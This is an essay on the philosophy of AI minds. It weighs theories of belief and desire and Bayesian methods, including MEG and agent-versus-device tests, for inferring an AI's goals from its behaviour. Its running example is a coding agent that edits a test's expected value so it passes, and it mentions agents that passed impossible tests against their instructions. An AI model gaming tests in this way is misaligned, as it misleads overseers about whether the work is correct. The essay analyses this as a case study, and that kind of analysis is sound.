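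The most common objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Suppose the judge has only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn, far fewer than in real life, and the conversation lasts thirty turns. The table then needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries for the last turn alone, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just a capacity for sensible replies, even a physically impossible machine with that capacity would be intelligent, and it seems clear that this one wouldn't be.

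The lookup-table argument is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly about anything. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that any system people could actually build is intelligent if it has this ability. The table's size even supports that claim a little. No real machine could store the table, so a real machine that copes with long and unpredictable conversations must produce its replies from something far more compact. That is a reason to expect some organisation inside the machine, but not yet a reason to think the organisation includes beliefs.

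The machine would also have nothing to say once the hour was up, but that doesn't seem like a very good reason to deny it the capacity, because human conversations end too, and the makers could extend the table to cover more than a lifetime.

Other critics accept that the machine is possible but insist that it would be intelligent. They suspect that we picture something like a telephone directory and forget how much good judgement the table would contain. Block thought that this judgement belonged to the people who wrote the table, much as the wit of a recorded speech belongs to the speaker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, offer interpretationists a way to agree with him. They observe that even an interpretationist would hesitate to credit a marionette with beliefs, however lifelike its movements, and suggest that this is because the puppeteer's thoughts about each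 movement explain it. A requirement that nobody's thoughts about a system's behaviour explain that behaviour in this way would exclude marionettes, characters in novels and, it seems, Block's machine. Language models meet this requirement, since their developers don't decide on individual replies. But a table that came into existence by accident would also meet it, so someone who thinks that this table would be no more intelligent than Block's has to explain why by appealing to how the machine works inside.

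### Representations that carry content

Representationalists hold that a system has a belief only if it has an inner state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. According to Jerry Fodor, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, a psychological theory counts as positing beliefs and desires only if it posits states that meet three conditions. We must be able to evaluate the states against the world, as true or false, or as satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them, such as the rule that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

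Behaviour bears most directly on the generalisations. If the coding agent's edits, reports and later choices all fit the belief that the test expects 3, the agent acts as everyday psychology would predict. But different causes could produce this behaviour. One agent might have a single state that stands for "the test expects 3" and use it whenever it edits, reports or plans. Another might have a separate rule for each activity, with nothing in common between them. The first agent meets Fodor's conditions better, even if the two never behave differently.

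Fred Dretske asked how an inner state gets its content. He started from the way smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that p if and only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Carrying information can't be all there is to belief, because then nobody could believe anything false. Dretske therefore tied a state's content to the information it carried when the subject finished learning to use it. After that, the state can occur when p is false, and the subject is then mistaken.

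If an agent responds differently to faulty tests and sound ones, and everything it does passes through its activations, then those activations must carry some information about which tests are faulty. But they might not represent the fault as such. They might represent only that the test contains an unusual number. Finding out which of these they came to represent in training takes evidence beyond this difference in behaviour.

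### States defined by their roles

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, including its effects on other mental states as well as on behaviour. Putnam's early version, machine functionalism, identified a creature's mental states with the states of an abstract computer that describes how its mind works. A simple example is a ticket machine that charges two coins per ticket and has two states. In state A, a coin produces no ticket and moves the machine to state B. In state B, a coin produces a ticket and moves the machine back to A. These roles define the states, so it makes no difference whether the machine contains gears or chips.

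Suppose another ticket machine goes through four states in turn and prints a ticket after the second and the fourth. No customer could tell it from the two-state machine. Even a complete record of a system's behaviour rules out only those descriptions of its states that would have produced different behaviour, so it doesn't settle which states the system goes through. A functionalist can therefore deny that Block's machine has beliefs, although it gives all the replies that a believer would.

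David Lewis proposed a method for defining mental terms that doesn't rely on abstract computers. We collect the platitudes that everyone accepts about beliefs, desires and other mental states, and join them into one long sentence. We then replace each mental term with a variable and say that something fits it. The result is a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. With only two platitudes about the coding agent, it might read:

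∃b ∃d (seeing the failed result normally causes b, and b together with d normally causes an edit to the test).

Here b is the belief that the test stands in the way, and d is the desire for it to pass. If some pair of states fits the description, those states are the belief and the desire. A real list of platitudes would be very long, and few states would fit all of it. The agent's edit is some evidence that the sentence is true, but part of the sentence is a causal claim about what happens between the failed result and the edit. We can't observe that process from outside, but we can test the claim indirectly, for instance by changing what the agent sees and checking whether its behaviour changes as we would expect given b and d.

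Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, and how much they require of a system depends on where they get those roles. Psychofunctionalists take them from the science of human cognition instead of from common sense. An AI system built very differently from a human might then lack beliefs however sensibly it behaved, which is why critics call the view chauvinistic.

### Language agents

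Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent begins with a short biography and records what it observes in English. The program prompts the model to rate how important each memory is, draw general conclusions from the memories and write a plan for the day. The agent acts on the plan and revises it when something unexpected happens. When Park and colleagues gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, it invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do there and added their suggestions to its plans.

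An interpretationist can hardly make sense of all these conversations without mentioning the party. More surprisingly, the agent also does well on Fodor's conditions. The sentences in its files are true or false, and they affect what it does in roughly the way that beliefs and desires would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that the language is English. They think the agents also have beliefs and desires by Lewis's method, because the designers built the files to work as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do. Psychofunctionalists may disagree, as may philosophers who include conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief. One of these philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel, would allow that an agent with all the other dispositions is a borderline case.

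This is a strong result for a system from 2023, but it depends heavily on the files. A shopping list is also in English and affects what a shopper buys, yet most people would say that the shopper has the desires and the list only records them. A defender could answer that the agent has nothing else to consult, so its files serve the same function as human memory. We can check this for a particular agent, without seeing its weights, by deleting the sentence about the party. If the agent stops inviting people, the sentence was affecting its behaviour, but if it keeps inviting them, its desire, supposing it has one, is somewhere else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model on its own, because they aren't sure its desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent.

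### Better evidence for representations than for desires

Goldstein and Levinstein, who treat stability as the crucial question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look inside the model. They draw five conditions from different theories of representation. A state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owe its function to a process of selection. They argue, mostly from experiments on activations, that language models meet all five.

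Some of their evidence comes from behaviour, and it bears on Block's argument. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment they left every game that began with one of them out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games as on the others, which it couldn't have done by looking them up. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with the 1's position labelled as north or east. GPT-3 could then label positions to the south and west. It had apparently learned from text how the four directions relate, and needed only a few examples to apply this to the grid.

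Some philosophers explain what a state represents by selection. They say a toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training selects in a similar way, by keeping the weights that improve predictions. They don't think it matters that training adjusts the weights in a definite direction, whereas mutations are random.

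Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary results. According to one analysis, the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Some models that had learned "A is B" couldn't work out that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that these models may still have representations, but very complex ones that depend on context. That may be true, but the more a representation depends on context, the less it resembles a belief, which people can normally use for many different purposes.

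Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. To assess whether language models have such dispositions, Goldstein and Levinstein rely partly on games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to accept a smaller share as the responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

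The evidence seems weaker than that. A player who has learned what it is like to receive a low offer might well become more generous, but any earlier text in a conversation can change what a model does next, whether or not the model has learned anything. Elsewhere in their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein treat this sensitivity to prompts as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. To count the change in GPT-3's offers as evidence of a stable goal, we would need to know what the goal was and show that it predicts this change and not others.

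The July 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds a discussion of coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and debug code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this behaviour hard to dismiss, but they give three reasons for caution. The user's prompt sets the agent's goals. The agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Following Raphaël Millière, they also think current training methods give a model a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no clear order of priority among them.

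The patchwork is the most worrying of these, because if an agent's tendencies don't form a consistent set of goals, there may be no desire for an interpreter to find. The others are less worrying. People often take their goals from an employer and still want to achieve them, and the agents that passed impossible tests were pursuing a goal that went against their instructions. An agent with files like those in Smallville keeps its memories, and even a person with severe amnesia can want things.

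Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways to defend the claim that a model has desires even though its behaviour is unstable. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that the agent in a chess game wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. This fits the behaviour within a conversation, but such desires would be little help in predicting what the model will do in the next one. The other is to say that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. That would explain inconsistent answers as insincerity, but almost any answer might please somebody, so the explanation needs an independent account of what pleases each user. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend varying the prompts in games to see which strategies persist.

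Until someone does that, they regard the case as open on either theory. They expect it to be easier to settle under representationalism, even though interpretationism seems to require less, because researchers can examine every activation in a model but have far less behaviour to study than they have with people.

### Consciousness, pleasure and contact with the world

Some critics think AI systems lack something that no amount of organised behaviour could make up for. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to several of them in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers knows things, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and they argue that actions come with intentions, and intentions with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full-blown cognitive agent on a par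 with human beings, unless a critic can name something it lacks and show that the lack matters.

They decline to discuss consciousness on the grounds that the subject is too hard, that the word may not refer to any one thing, and that scientists who study animal minds have made progress on belief and planning without it. This is a sensible way to limit a book, but it doesn't answer Strawson's claim that belief and desire require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to answer him by arguing that if advanced aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Many people will agree, though Strawson could say that anyone who felt sure of the aliens' desires was already assuming that they had feelings.

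A narrower objection is that wanting something means being disposed to enjoy its seeming to be so, and that language models have no desires because they can't enjoy anything. Cappelen and Dever first reply that people often want things without any such pleasure. Dever wants to run another 50-kilometre race, but takes no pleasure in seeming to have done so. They then suggest that pleasure might just be a state that motivates action, which a model could have. If neither reply works, they are prepared to argue in reverse that since ChatGPT has desires, and desires require pleasure, ChatGPT must feel pleasure. The race example is their strongest argument. The reversed argument is valid, but it will persuade few critics, because it works only for someone who is more confident that ChatGPT has desires than that it feels no pleasure.

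One complaint is that models have no contact with the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It has never seen the things the islanders talk about, so Bender and Koller think it can't connect the islanders' words to anything. Cappelen and Dever answer that people can talk about Plato or mountains they have never visited, because their words come to them through a chain of other speakers. A model trained on human writing gets its words through the same kind of chain. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point and add that many models now process images as well as text.

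This reply explains how a model's use of "Paris" can be about Paris, but it does less to address Shanahan's worry that a believer must also be able to revise its beliefs in the light of evidence. Cappelen and Dever give an example in which ChatGPT is told about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue. It puts the chance that a randomly chosen marble is red at 99.9 percent, then lowers this to zero when told that the marble is small. They also note that plenty of dogmatic people have beliefs. The marble example shows that ChatGPT can revise an answer based on what someone tells it. The coding agent can also revise an answer after running a test.

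### What remains if behaviour is only evidence

Someone who accepts everything that Putnam and Block claimed can still infer beliefs from behaviour. Cappelen and Dever do so, and they insist that their argument is about evidence, not about what a belief consists of. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. He might not have killed anyone, but this bare possibility doesn't make us less confident. In the same way, they think, the bare possibility of a machine like Block's is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands us.

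Cappelen and Dever are right that a possible counterexample doesn't cancel evidence. But when Jones is found standing over a corpse, we trust the evidence against him because we know a good deal about how people come to be in that position. Cappelen and Dever think we can trust our judgement about minds for a similar reason. They say it is well over 99 percent reliable, since we almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a thing. In a note, they consider the worry that we succeed only by recognising people, who happen to have minds. If so, we would have less reason to expect success with something that isn't a person. They reply that our judgements don't seem to depend on physical form, since we ascribe mental states to fictional creatures with bodies very unlike ours. That may show only that we can follow a story whose author has given the creatures minds. A language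 model is a harder case, because it learned to write from people and might sound like them whether or not it has a mind.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a similar but more cautious view. He holds that being able to explain a system well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it indicates that it has them, but doesn't define having them. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that its owner can drive, but the ability doesn't consist of owning a licence. List also quotes Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who describe the question of whether language models have beliefs as "largely an empirical matter". They argue that training rewards a model only for predicting text, but keeping track of what is true might help it do that, just as accurate beliefs about the route help someone travel from Prague to Toronto. Researchers can investigate whether a given model does this.

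Looking inside the system may not settle the matter so neatly. Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker who forms sentences using rough shortcuts. A separate part of the speaker's brain contains the rules of grammar, and it occasionally checks the sentences and corrects the shortcuts. They think this speaker follows the rules even when that part is idle. If so, a researcher who examined the coding agent at the moment of its edit and found only shortcuts couldn't yet conclude that it had no belief about the test. The researcher would also need to know how training had shaped the shortcuts, and whether it had corrected them whenever they stopped reflecting which tests were faulty.

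## Weighing behaviour as probabilistic evidence

Suppose we treat the coding agent's edit as evidence of what the agent believes and wants, without settling what beliefs and desires are. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the agent was to make the edit with the attitudes in question, and how likely without them. Behaviour is a probabilistic indicator of an attitude if it is more likely when a system has the attitude than when it doesn't.

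Since a belief explains an action only together with a desire, we have to weigh them in pairs. Write B for a belief and D for a desire. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(B, D | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | B, D) × P(B, D).

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the belief and desire seemed together before we saw the behaviour. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a system with this belief and desire would behave as this one did. We multiply the two for every belief-desire pair we are considering, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. These results are the posteriors, our revised probabilities.

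### Two edits by the coding agent

The agent changed the 3 in the test to a 2. It may have taken a shortcut, because it wanted a passing test and thought it was allowed to edit the file (H1). It may have been making a repair, because it wanted correct code and thought the test was faulty (H2). Or it may have acted out of habit, repeating a pattern common in its training material without any such belief or desire (H3).

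Suppose the programmer gives the shortcut, repair and habit explanations priors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. She thinks the agent would edit the test with probability 0.6 if it were taking a shortcut or making a repair, and 0.2 if it were acting from habit. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.08, which add up to 0.44. Dividing each product by 0.44 gives posteriors of about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18.

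The edit has cut the probability of the habit by more than half, but the programmer is as unsure as before whether the agent was taking a shortcut or making a repair. This is because of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. The ratio for the shortcut against the habit is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The ratio for the shortcut against the repair is 1, so the edit doesn't help her choose between those two.

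She restores the 3 and opens a new session. She sets the same task, but adds that a colleague has checked the test and it is correct. If the agent only wants the test to pass, this may make no difference, so she leaves the chance that it edits the test at 0.6. If it wants correct code, it should now change the function instead, so she lowers the chance to 0.05. Under the habit explanation, she leaves the chance at 0.2. The agent edits the test again.

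| Explanation | Prior | Chance of first edit | After first edit | Chance of second edit | After second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (H1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Repair (H2) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Habit (H3) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

She would also have learned something if the agent had left the test alone. The same calculation would then have given 0.23 for the shortcut, 0.56 for the repair and 0.21 for the habit.

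Rerunning the original prompt would have taught the programmer much less. On these numbers, ten edits in ten runs would practically eliminate the habit hypothesis but leave the shortcut and repair hypotheses at 0.5 each, and even a thousand edits would not separate those two. More runs of a prompt help only to separate hypotheses that predict different responses to it. Once she told the agent that the test was correct, an agent that wanted a pass should act differently from one that wanted correct code.

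How much she learns also depends on how the agent understands the new sentence. It might take "the test is correct" as a hint to leave the test alone, which would make even an agent that wanted a pass less likely to edit it. If that agent's chance of editing fell to 0.2, the second edit would raise the probability of the shortcut only to 0.59.

### From attitudes to likelihoods

The programmer guessed her likelihoods. To calculate them, she would need a model of how an agent with a given belief and desire chooses what to do. The usual starting point is the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs and the utilities from its desires.

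We could assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. But then a single slip would have a likelihood of zero and would refute a hypothesis outright, however well it explained everything else. A more forgiving model is the softmax choice rule,

P(a | B, D) = exp(β·EU(a)) / Σ exp(β·EU(a′)),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β is a number that measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β increases, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best one. Under this rule, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

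This has the same form as the formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. But the network computes its token scores itself, whereas the observer calculates the expected utilities from attitudes that the agent may not have.

Suppose the coding agent can edit the test, rewrite the function, or stop and report a problem. If it wants a passing test, these options might have expected utilities of 2, 1 and 0, because editing the test makes it pass with little work and reporting a problem doesn't make it pass. With β at 0.8, the softmax rule gives editing a probability of 0.61, close to the programmer's guess. If the agent instead wants correct code and thinks the test is faulty, the expected utilities might be 2 for editing, 1 for reporting and 0 for rewriting a sound function. Editing then has the same probability as before.

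Once the agent learns that the test is correct, its desire for correct code gives it reason to act differently. Rewriting the function is now worth 2, reporting is still worth 1, and editing a correct test might be worth −1. The probability of the edit falls to 0.06. The desire hasn't changed, so the whole drop comes from the change in belief. The utilities are invented, like the earlier numbers, but the programmer now has to state what she thinks the agent wants and how strongly, so someone else can challenge each assumption.

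### Inferring goals from movement

Psychologists have used this method to study how people read one another's minds. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with the planning problem, in which one knows an agent's goal and works out what it should do. They then reversed it with Bayes' rule, to work out a goal from what the agent did:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

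In their experiments, people watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. The film paused partway, and they rated how likely each destination was. The model gave every step a small penalty, so an alien would tend to take the shortest route, and included softmax noise to allow for detours.

Some mazes had a solid wall, and an alien that walked around it could equally well have been going to A or B. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, and people who saw the alien walk around the wall anyway thought B much less likely. The same path was evidence against B only when the alien had passed up a better route there. Similarly, the coding agent's edit is stronger evidence about its desires if the agent also had an easy way to report a faulty test.

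The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally. This version's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. However, a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because in most of the films that move pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The rule did worse when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route made the goal clear.

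A later experiment in the same paper separated the explanations more clearly. People watched an alien make an apparent detour on the way to its destination up to four times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for an intermediate stop, 0.54 with those of the crude rule, and about zero with those of a model with a single fixed destination. People were more confident that the alien meant to stop somewhere along the way when the detour was longer, and when the alien passed through the same place from different starting points.

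Baker and colleagues compare this to someone who regularly goes a few blocks out of their way between work and home. The detour suggests an errand, such as buying groceries at a shop on that route. The evidence is stronger if the person also passes the shop on the way home from a doctor's office on the other side of town, since no quirk of the usual route could explain that. The programmer used the same reasoning when she changed the agent's situation instead of repeating it.

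### The missing food truck

In the maze study, the aliens could see everything, so the model treated their beliefs as identical to the facts. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also included what an agent can see.

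In one experiment, people imagined a student looking for lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people infer that he wanted Mexican food most, even though the Mexican truck never appears, and that he set out with the false belief that it was probably behind the building.

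The model reaches this conclusion by multiplying four probabilities:

The joint probability of an agent's situation, what it sees, its old and new beliefs, its desire and its action can be modelled as P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | what the agent sees, old belief) × P(what the agent sees | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation).

Inferring which food truck a man prefers from the route he walks requires a prior and a model of what he can see, how he revises his beliefs and how he chooses, with a softmax function giving the probability of each action. Walking past the Korean truck takes extra steps, so he would be unlikely to do it unless he hoped for something better. He turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, which suggests that he had hoped for the Mexican truck, the only other option.

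Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 short animations, which varied the trucks, the buildings and the path. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their judgements of desires and 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model. When it assumed that walking took no effort, the correlations fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. When it assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, they were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. The model therefore needed to represent what the student expected to find in order to match people's judgements of what he wanted.

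The evidence for beliefs is less clear. A rule based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the data, reached 0.77 in predicting people's judgements of belief, about the same as the full model, though it did worse on desires. In a second experiment, 176 people had to infer the locations of three food carts from the path of someone who could see them. There the full model did better, reaching 0.91 compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

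These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no desire for Mexican food, and the experimenters had chosen its path. The studies support the view that people attribute attitudes roughly in line with Bayes' rule, at least when they watch something move around a simple scene. They don't show that the attributions are true, let alone that the same habits of attribution are reliable for language models.

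### Agent or device

The people in the maze study were told in advance that the dot was an intelligent alien, but a programmer has no such assurance about the coding agent. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tried to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They defined a device as something best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something best described by a goal it pursues. They presented this as a formal version of Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances.

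Write M(agent) for the average probability that the possible agents give to the observed behaviour, weighted by the prior of each, and M(device) for the same average over the possible devices. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, and took a best step towards it with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. Unlike the softmax rule, this makes a disastrous mistake just as likely as a trivial one. Each possible device chose its next move based only on its last move and what was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

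When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device, because "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough. A simple device would have been unlikely to get there.

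The coding agent's habit is a device in this sense, and the result would depend on how simple a rule could reproduce its edits. Being a fixed mechanism would not by itself be evidence against its having a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that proposes moves by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

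### Measuring goal-directedness

The result for the triangle is a choice between two labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. They also start from Dennett's intentional stance. For a given utility function U, they work out how systems pursuing U with different degrees of competence would behave, pick the one that best predicts the actual behaviour, and ask how far it improves on guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, the score is

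MEG(U) = max over β of the average of [log p(a | s, β) − log(1/n)].

Here p(a | s, β) is the softmax probability of action a in situation s, and the average is over what the system actually does. When there are several decisions, one adds up their terms. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". One reason to use softmax is that it is the most random, or highest-entropy, way of behaving that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success.

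In the simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best softmax prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, while guessing at random has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. As evidence, a score of 0.19 per decision over 20 decisions typically amounts to odds of almost 50 to 1 in favour of the goal over pure chance.

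This definition sensibly leaves the score unchanged when every utility is doubled and always gives a system zero for a goal it can't affect. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the top score for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always running away from the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always running towards it, and they note that one could give the score a negative sign in such cases.

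One test of the measure used a small grid world where the system has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. A good strategy's score dropped towards zero as the strategy became more random. When the strategy stayed optimal but the target was made larger, the score for reaching the target also fell, because more strategies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. The score stayed high when it was calculated using the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The system always went to the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

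A high score means only that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance. A simple rule might predict it just as well. If a hidden magnet always pulled the mouse to the cheese, the mouse would still score 0.69. The test for agents and devices checks whether the goal predicts better than a simple rule would, so the two methods are useful together.

The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. Any system whose behaviour is fully predictable gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. For the coding agent, we would need to measure outcomes outside the text, such as whether the test passes and whether the function is correct. Even then, a low score might only mean that we had measured the wrong outcomes.

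### Where the calculation goes wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how the system chooses, and an error in that model can badly distort the conclusions. In the softmax example, with β at 0.8, the second edit favours the shortcut over the repair by about 10 to 1. If the programmer thought the agent more reliable and set β to 3, the same edit would favour the shortcut by about 8,000 to 1. An observer who overestimates how consistently a system acts on its attitudes will become far too confident about what those attitudes are.

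When we use a choice model, we can also mistake inability for lack of desire. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but not the skill. In its experiments, the agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally hard, but sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. If we judged such an agent only on hard tasks, we might wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying.

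People don't always choose rationally. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may be right to assume efficient planning when someone walks to lunch, but may then carry that assumption over to decisions that people make badly. There is even less reason to assume that a language model plans efficiently, because its choices can change with the wording of a prompt.

The habit explanation also needs a model, and the programmer's figure of 0.2 was only a guess about how common the pattern is. Suppose she instead treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ten edits in ten runs then have a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, under the habit, but only 0.006 under the shortcut, whose rate is fixed at 0.6. With the original priors, the habit's posterior is now 0.91 instead of practically zero. If she is equally uncertain about the rates for the shortcut and the repair, she learns nothing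 from the ten edits about which explanation is right. This is another reason not to rely on how often the agent does something in a single situation.

Bayes' rule also compares only the explanations that someone has thought to include, so even overwhelming odds don't guarantee that the list is complete. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When each possible agent had a single fixed goal, the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. When agents could switch goals, the odds for the same path favoured an agent by hundreds of trillions to 1.

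The best explanation on the list may still predict the data poorly, so we have to check how well each hypothesis predicts the data as well as how the hypotheses compare. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the posterior probability that it was a device was 0.92, yet the device and agent hypotheses both predicted its path slightly worse than rolling a four-sided die would have done. The programmer's list also leaves out an agent that wants to do as it is told and takes "make the test pass" literally. That agent would probably have made both edits, so it should get part of the 0.81 probability assigned to the shortcut.

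The priors are a matter of judgement as well. One principled approach gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler hypotheses get higher priors. But L depends on the language used for the description. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that penalises devices for the time they take to compute their outputs. This version doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so it might classify almost everything as an agent, and they suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on an agent's goal. That may be reasonable, but a different correction could change the result in a close case.

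Different priors often matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a second programmer trusts the agent and starts with 0.1 for the shortcut, 0.8 for the repair and 0.1 for the habit. After the two edits, she gives the shortcut 0.56, against her colleague's 0.81. If the agent makes another edit in a fresh session after being told again that the test is correct, they reach 0.92 and 0.95. Their estimates converge only because the shortcut and the repair make different predictions about sessions in which the agent is told the test is correct. If they had only rerun the original prompt, the second programmer would have kept thinking the repair eight times as likely as the shortcut, however many edits she saw.

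## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and desires

The programmer could tell a shortcut from a repair by changing the agent's situation. But some explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so no record of the agent's choices can show which one is correct.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised an early version of this problem in the 1950s, as an objection to behaviourism. A gardener who leaves her seedlings uncovered may want them to survive and expect a mild night, or she may expect frost and want to be rid of them. So a behaviourist can't define either beliefs or desires in terms of behaviour without mentioning the other. Philosophers call this the holism of belief and desire.

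### Trading probability against value

Suppose an agent pays 1 to avoid a risk. It may think it has a 0.2 chance of losing 10, or a 0.4 chance of losing 5. Either way, it expects to lose 2, so it will pay 1 but refuse to pay 3.

The same trade is available for any decision. Let p(s) be the agent's credence that the world is in state s, and u(s,a) the value it places on doing a in that state. Now pick different credences q(s), making sure that q is above zero wherever p is, and adjust the values to compensate:

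u′(s,a) = u(s,a) × p(s)/q(s).

When we work out the expected utility of an action, q cancels:

Σ q(s) u′(s,a) = Σ p(s) u(s,a).

If a change in an agent's beliefs is offset by a change in its desires, every action keeps its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. Under the softmax rule, it also makes the same mistakes as often as before. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1 for every choice.

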